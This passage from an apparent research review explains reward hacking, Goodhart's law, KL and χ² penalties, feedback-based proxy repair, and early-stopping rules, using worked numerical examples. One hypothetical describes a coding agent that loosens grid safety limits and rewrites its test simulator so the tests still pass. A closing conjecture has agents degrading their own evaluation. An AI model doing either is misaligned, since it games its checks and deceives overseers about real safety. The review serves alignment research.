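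In their experiments, the penalty did improve results. The table gives the median true return over five runs, where higher is better. The glucose simulation reverses the rewards used by Pan and colleagues, so the proxy emphasises cost and the true reward measures health.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with χ² penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
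| COVID | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not run |

In the traffic and glucose simulations, training with the penalty achieved about 85 per cent of the improvement from training on the true reward, but in the COVID simulation it achieved only 11 per cent. These results use the best-performing penalty strength, which a designer could not identify without the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues also had to estimate χ² with a second neural network, so the proof does not strictly cover the agents they trained.

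Chatbot developers commonly penalise changes in a model's action probabilities instead of its visit counts. The two penalties are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single response, but they can differ greatly over many steps. For example, giving slightly less insulin each time barely changes the action probabilities, but can push a patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can provide a general guarantee like theirs.

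Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, tighten the bound by calculating the worst true return consistent with the given correlation. They then train the agent to maximise that worst-case return. For the even mix of A and B, their bound equals the true return, 0.7. In their experiments, this method gave better worst-case returns than the original penalty. It still requires a value for r and a base policy that covers everything the new policy does.

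### Repairing a proxy with feedback

A designer can also correct the proxy instead of keeping the agent close to a base policy. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill train an agent on the proxy and ask people to compare its behaviour with that of a reference policy. They learn a correction from these comparisons, add it to the proxy and train again. The method mainly lowers rewards that were too high, because most known cases of hacking involve a proxy that overvalues something.

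They prove that if two successive rounds of training produce the same policy, its true return is at least that of the reference policy. The proof does not show that the policy will ever stop changing. It assumes that training finds the best policy for each corrected reward, that people compare every possible pair of trajectories from the two policies, and that the corrected reward agrees with all their answers. Those answers must be free of error and based on regret, which is how far each action falls short of the best one available.

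The result means that the corrected proxy is unhackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense, but only on a set of two policies, the trained one and the reference. It is therefore compatible with Theorem 1, which concerns much larger sets. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove the stronger result that, for another version of the method, the average shortfall from the best possible policy tends to zero over many rounds. This version tolerates some errors in people's answers, but it requires the true return to be a weighted sum of known features, and they did not test this version.

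The version they tested matched or beat every alternative in all four environments above other than the chatbot. The simulated answers contained errors and were based on total reward instead of regret, so the method can work even when the proof's assumptions fail. In the traffic and COVID simulations, training for longer on the repaired proxy did no harm. In the glucose simulation, performance eventually declined, so the repaired proxy was safe only up to a certain amount of optimisation.

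## How much optimisation is safe: Goodhart's law and limits on capability

A hackable proxy can still be worth optimising up to a point. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is often stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Karwowski and colleagues ask when and why this happens during training.

### Why true reward rises and then falls

Their explanation uses the polytope of achievable visit counts. Training starts from a policy inside the polytope and, in their idealised account, always moves in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest. In the interior, that is the direction of the proxy reward itself, so if the angle between the proxy and the true reward is below 90 degrees, each step there also raises the true return. When the path reaches a boundary, where some action's count has fallen to zero, it follows the boundary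 in whatever direction still raises the proxy, which may lead away from the true reward. The path can meet many boundaries before it reaches the proxy's maximum, and the true return may start to fall at any of them or at none.

The angle ignores any part of a reward that cannot affect how policies compare, so an angle of zero means the two rewards rank all policies identically. In the three-action example, subtracting each reward's average removes this part. Let the true rewards of A, B and C again be 0.4, 1 and 0, and let the proxy now be 1, 0.8 and 0. Subtracting the averages gives (−0.067, 0.533, −0.467) for the true reward and (0.4, 0.2, −0.6) for the proxy. The angle between them is about 47.5 degrees.

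Training starts from random choice. For every six percentage points of probability that C loses, A gains four and B gains two. Once C's probability reaches zero, only moving probability from B to A can raise the proxy return further.

| Point on the path | A | B | C | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.6 | 0.467 |
| Boundary | 0.556 | 0.444 | 0 | 0.911 | 0.667 |
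| Proxy's maximum | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

Most of the proxy gain comes before the boundary, and the true reward falls only after it. The true reward can start to fall at a boundary only if the angle between it and the proxy is larger than the angle between the proxy and the boundary's perpendicular. Here those angles are 47.5 and 10.9 degrees, so the condition is met. A more accurate proxy is at a smaller angle to the true reward, so it is less likely to cause Goodharting.

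Real training follows a smoother path. If the agent receives a bonus of size α for randomness, each action's probability in this example is proportional to e^(proxy reward/α). As α shrinks, the true return rises to about 0.596, near α = 0.4, and then falls towards 0.4. The peak is lower than 0.667 because the agent starts to choose B less often while it still chooses C about 5 per cent of the time.

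### Jumps between corners

Suppose the designers improve this proxy by gradually mixing in the true reward. When the mixture is a quarter true reward, A and B tie at 0.85, and the angle between the mixture and the true reward is 36.6 degrees. Full training ends at "always B", for a true return of 1, if the mixture contains slightly more of the true reward than this, and at "always A", for a true return of 0.4, if it contains slightly less. Karwowski and colleagues show the same jump in an environment with two states and two actions, where the best policy for the proxy switches corners as the angle passes a critical value.

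The jump resembles the phase transitions of Pan and colleagues, and an appendix to the preprint by Karwowski and colleagues uses the same term for the turn at a boundary. But Pan and colleagues changed the agent while keeping the proxy fixed. Here the proxy changes and the agent's options stay the same, so the geometry is not a law about capability. Greater capability can add corners to the polytope, but the geometry does not determine whether a new corner is better or worse than the old ones.

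The critical angle also depends on the environment and on the direction of the error. In the example, a proxy that errs towards C instead of A could be up to 83 degrees off before full training left B, but in other environments the margin can be tiny. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an agent that waits a long time in a neutral state, passes through an unpleasant intermediate step worth −1, reaches a valuable goal, and then starts again. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the goal is worth 100 and the wait averages 100 steps. Repeating the cycle then earns about 0.97 per step. If the proxy gives the intermediate step a reward of 5 because it leads to the goal, the agent does best on the proxy by staying at that step forever, which earns a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible. The two rewards are only 3 degrees apart, but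 the critical angle is about 1 degree.

This kind of error is easy to make, because people often choose things as means to an end. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may dislike vegetables but want to be healthy. Marklund and colleagues prove that a standard way of learning rewards from people's choices can treat such means as ends. Their severe result concerns one small environment, and they leave open how often real environments share its structure.

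### A rule for stopping early

A designer who cannot see the true reward may still be able to bound its angle from the proxy. Call this bound θ. Karwowski and colleagues prove that some reward within θ of the proxy falls between two successive policies exactly when

(gain in proxy return) / (distance between the policies' visit counts) < sin(θ) × (length of the projected proxy).

The left-hand side measures how closely the step follows the proxy. If the step is at an angle α to the proxy, a reward on the far side of the proxy can be at an angle of α + θ to the step. If α + θ exceeds 90 degrees, the step lowers that reward. The rule is to stop before the first step that satisfies the inequality.

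In the example, the projected proxy has length √0.56, or about 0.748, so the threshold is 0.737 × 0.748, or about 0.552. Before the boundary, the proxy gains 0.748 per unit of distance, so training continues. Along the boundary it gains only 0.2/√2, or about 0.141, so training stops, with a true return of 0.667. Implementations should use the inequality rather than the published pseudocode, because both the preprint and the 2024 conference version reverse the comparison, which in this example would stop training before its first step.

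If the gain per unit of distance keeps shrinking, as it does under steepest ascent, the rule picks whichever policy on the path has the best worst-case return over all rewards within θ. If the gain sometimes rises again, the rule may stop too soon, but it still prevents a fall in true return. It can also stop too soon when the proxy is closer to the true reward than the designer fears. If the two had been identical in the example, stopping at the boundary would have given up the last 0.089 of return.

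### What the experiments found

Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small synthetic environments: grids of up to 14 by 14 squares (some with a cliff to avoid), branching trees, and randomly generated environments of up to 512 states. In each, they drew two random rewards, treated one as the true reward, and blended the two in varying proportions to make proxies. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 data points.

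That figure depends on the mixture of proxies, which ranged from nearly perfect to nearly unrelated, and it includes any fall, however small, so it does not estimate how often real projects fail. In follow-up experiments that varied one property of the environment at a time, Karwowski and colleagues found that average falls, including runs with no fall, were roughly 3 per cent or less of the range between the worst and best true returns. Proxies further from the true reward led to larger falls and earlier peaks. Agents that gave more weight to the distant future also had slightly larger falls.

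The number of states made no significant difference. Environments with more actions had very slightly smaller falls, although Pan and colleagues would count a larger action space as greater capability. This is only weak evidence about capability, because it compares different random environments rather than an agent and a more capable version of it.

Early stopping prevented Goodharting every time, but on average it lost about 10 per cent of the true reward in the random environments and about 44 per cent in the cliff environments. The losses varied widely. The typical loss in the random environments was close to zero, but in some runs in other environments early stopping lost all of the reward. In other runs it gained reward, because full training would have done worse. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the method only where avoiding a fall in true reward matters more than performing well.

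### Knowing the angle

Outside such experiments, a designer would have to estimate θ, perhaps from expert judgements or from the amount of data behind a learned reward. If the estimate is too low, the stopping rule can fail. In the example, a designer who believed the angle was at most 10 degrees would calculate a threshold of 0.130 instead of 0.552, and training would continue past the boundary to "always A", as if there were no stopping rule.

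When Karwowski and colleagues presented their work on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, one commenter objected that Goodhart's law is about generalisation, not approximation, because maximising a proxy that is nearly right for every policy does little harm. As an example of a real failure, the commenter cited a British bounty on dead snakes, which was reasonable until people started farming snakes to collect it, at which point it was no longer even approximately right.

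The theorem does formally cover this case. The angle between the bounty and the true goal depends on every achievable policy, including snake farming, so it would be large. But a designer who had only seen people hunt snakes would have no reason to suspect this. The example is therefore a strong objection to using the rule in practice, though not to the proof.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reaches a related conclusion by treating the error in a proxy as a random quantity. Selecting only the very highest proxy scores remains useful if extreme values are more common in the true goal than in the error. As extreme errors become more common, further selection first becomes useless and can then become harmful. It is hard to tell from ordinary performance which case applies, because extreme values are rare there.

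Another commenter on the Alignment Forum pointed out that reinforcement learning on language models is probably very unlike steepest ascent through visit counts. One update to a neural network changes behaviour in many states at once, so training may not change direction where the theory predicts. The stopping inequality applies to any two policies, however they were trained, but using it requires measuring the distance between their visit counts. Liu and colleagues estimate ratios of visit counts by training a discriminator, a network that learns to tell the behaviour of two policies apart. This makes such measurements more feasible but adds another source of error.

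Designers can also reduce θ during training. Karwowski and colleagues describe a procedure that collects more information about the true reward whenever the rule would stop training, then continues with a better proxy. They prove that it ends at the best policy for the true reward after finitely many rounds, provided that the information can make θ as small as necessary. They did not test it, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use feedback to repair proxies in a broadly similar way.

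### How much information a safe proxy needs

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers what happens if nobody corrects the proxy or stops the optimisation. Its example is a highly capable coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software and is rewarded for having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them, and it rewrites the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designers could forbid both tricks if they thought of them, but there may be too many possible tricks to list in advance.

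Their main theorem puts a number on this difficulty. The designer fixes a proxy that scores outcomes, before the agent learns about its environment. The agent then learns the environment fully and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy score. For its average true reward to reach a safety threshold s, the proxy must carry at least

(1/p) × [s log₂(s/b) + (1 − s) log₂((1 − s)/(1 − b))]

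bits of information about the true reward. The baseline b is roughly the true reward that the agent would earn by optimising an unrelated goal, plus an allowance for how much that varies. The attainability p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face, for whichever outcome makes this chance highest.

The proxy works like a ranked list of outcomes. The agent goes down the list until it finds one it can achieve. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being achievable, the agent will typically pass about a million entries, so the designer must have put good outcomes in roughly the first million places. The expression in square brackets is the information needed for each place.

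With s = 0.5, b = 0.01 and p = one in a million, the expression in brackets equals 2.33 bits and the total is about 2.3 million bits, or 0.3 megabytes. A person who says which of two outcomes is better supplies at most one bit, so providing this much information would take at least 2.3 million comparisons. That is a lot of work, but feasible for a large company. If p is one in a trillion, the total is about 290 gigabytes.

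Marklund and colleagues call the requirement prohibitive because, in their coding example, describing one outcome might take terabytes and a safe proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But the formula includes only the bits needed to find some safe outcome, and this number grows slowly as safe outcomes become rarer. Lowering b from 0.01 to one in a trillion raises the total in the example only to about 19 million bits. For each place on the list to need a terabyte, b would have to be about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. It could conceivably be that small if almost every possible history of the world is worthless, but this would have to be assumed, because the theorem does not show it.

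The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad reveals nothing about the next. A second version relaxes this by grouping outcomes that have the same reward. The bound then depends on how attainable the most attainable group is. If one group consisted of outcomes in which the agent switches itself off and changes nothing else, and the agent could nearly always bring this about, p would be close to 1 and the bound would be little more than 2 bits. Marklund and colleagues argue that grouping will not help much, but their argument assumes that all the outcomes in a group are achievable in exactly the same environments. A broad group would often contain at least one outcome that the agent could achieve.

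The result is therefore a serious warning about a near-perfect optimiser with a fixed goal, in a world where safe outcomes are rare and hard to predict. It does not directly cover current AI systems. Developers usually stop training these systems early and deploy them with fixed weights, after which the systems do not explicitly maximise a reward. Marklund and colleagues leave open the question of when such systems are safe, and note that some researchers worry they might behave as if they were maximising a reward.

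### Limited optimisation

Under the same conditions, weaker optimisation can be safe and useful. Marklund and colleagues call this "Goldilocks' Law". They start from the best policies an agent could choose without knowing anything about its environment or the true reward, and penalise the agent for moving away from a random choice among those policies. They prove that, however few bits the designer can convey, some proxy and some strength of optimisation give a higher average true return than the starting policies. This requires only that some of the starting policies turn out better than others in practice.

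The three-action example behaves this way. When the starting point is random choice, the penalty produces the same policies as the bonus for randomness, with optimisation pressure equal to 1/α. The true return peaks at a pressure near 2.5 and stays above 0.467 up to about 10, beyond which the agent does worse than random choice. Marklund and colleagues describe their result as one about limiting capability, but here they vary optimisation pressure, since the agent knows its environment throughout.

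Their theorem shows only that a suitable proxy and optimisation pressure exist. It gives no method for finding them, and the improvement could be very small. They also suggest letting the agent keep learning what people want after deployment, which would remove the assumption of a fixed proxy, but they do not prove that this would avert catastrophe.

### A conjectured capability threshold

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) proves that if an agent divides limited effort among several aspects of quality, and its evaluators measure only some of them, it puts too little effort into the rest, so total quality is lower than it could be. Suppose two aspects matter equally, each yields quality equal to the square root of the effort spent on it, and the agent cares half as much about the unmeasured one. It then spends 80 per cent of its effort on the measured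 aspect, and total quality is about 5 per cent below the ideal. An agent with more effort to spend would still do better on both aspects, so this result does not show that quality falls as capability grows. Wang and Huang conjecture, but have not proved, that beyond some level of capability an agent would gain more by making its work harder to evaluate than by improving it, and that true quality could then fall as capability grows. The conjecture assumes that agents can deliberately degrade their own evaluation, and Wang and Huang have not shown in general that once the benefit of doing so exceeds the cost, it stays above it.
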